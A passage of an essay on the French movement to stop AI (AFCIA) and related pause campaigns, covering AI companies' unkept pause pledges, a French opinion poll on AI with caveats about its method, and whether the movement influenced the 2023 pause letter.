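One of the coalition's signatories is the president of Le Mouton numérique ("the digital sheep"), a collective that explicitly refuses to oppose AI wholesale. Its members told Gresea that spam filters and large language models are too different to judge together, and that being against AI is a comfortable position that offers little to act on. They added that some people depend on technology because society has not made itself accessible to them. They also reject Ellul's view that technique develops by itself, because it would rule out democratic control, and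 they say research on how societies choose technologies contradicts it. This criticism is awkward for AFCIA, which used Ellul to explain why AI is dangerous and then asked legislators to stop it.

### The companies' own promises to pause

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes three AI companies that have promised to pause in certain circumstances. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if they could no longer operate their systems safely. Sanders complained in September 2026 that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise.

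Promises like these leave each company to judge whether its own model has become too dangerous, and a company that stops alone gives its competitors time to get ahead. The 2023 signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the main laboratories. The weakness of voluntary promises is a good argument for a law or treaty that binds every company, but it adds little to AFCIA's case, since such a law could still be limited to frontier models.

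### French opinion

In spring 2026 the polling firm OpinionWay surveyed French people about AI for CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. According to CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, 8 per cent want to accelerate the development of AI in France and Europe, while 42 per cent want to slow it down sharply or pause it temporarily. Three quarters fear losing control of some AI systems. Nearly eight in ten favour international agreements against uses and capabilities of AI that threaten human life or fundamental rights.

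These results call for some caution because CeSIA campaigns for stricter rules and its article omits the sample size, survey dates and exact questions. The 42 per cent includes both people who want a pause and people who only want AI to slow down. Half of those polled did not choose a pause, a slowdown or acceleration. The article reports no question about a permanent ban.

Given a choice of priorities, 62 per cent of French respondents also said that AI should be "oriented above all towards safety, rights and ethics", against 21 per cent for performance and innovation. The majority view is close to ethical AI, the policy David and Sauviat reject. Most French people apparently share their unease about AI but disagree with their conclusion.

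### Did the authors influence anyone?

There is no evidence that David, Sauviat or AFCIA influenced the later campaigns. The 2023 letter does not mention them in its text or notes, and they are not among its prominent signatories, although several French researchers are. Their names are also missing from the 2025 statement, from Pause IA's case for a pause, and from the Hiatus manifesto and its list of first signatories. Someone in these groups may have read *La nouvelle barbarie* without citing it.

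The influence of the 2023 letter is much easier to trace. In March 2026 Sanders drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a bill to halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes a law on AI safety. The bill opens with warnings from experts and industry leaders and, according to a forum summary, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, cites both the letter and the 2025 statement.

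AFCIA and its successors resemble each other in large part because they read the same writers. The 2023 letter cites books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, both of whom AFCIA had named at its hearing. Russell also signed the letter. Azaïs and AFCIA both took their account of technology from Ellul, who had been writing about it since the 1950s.
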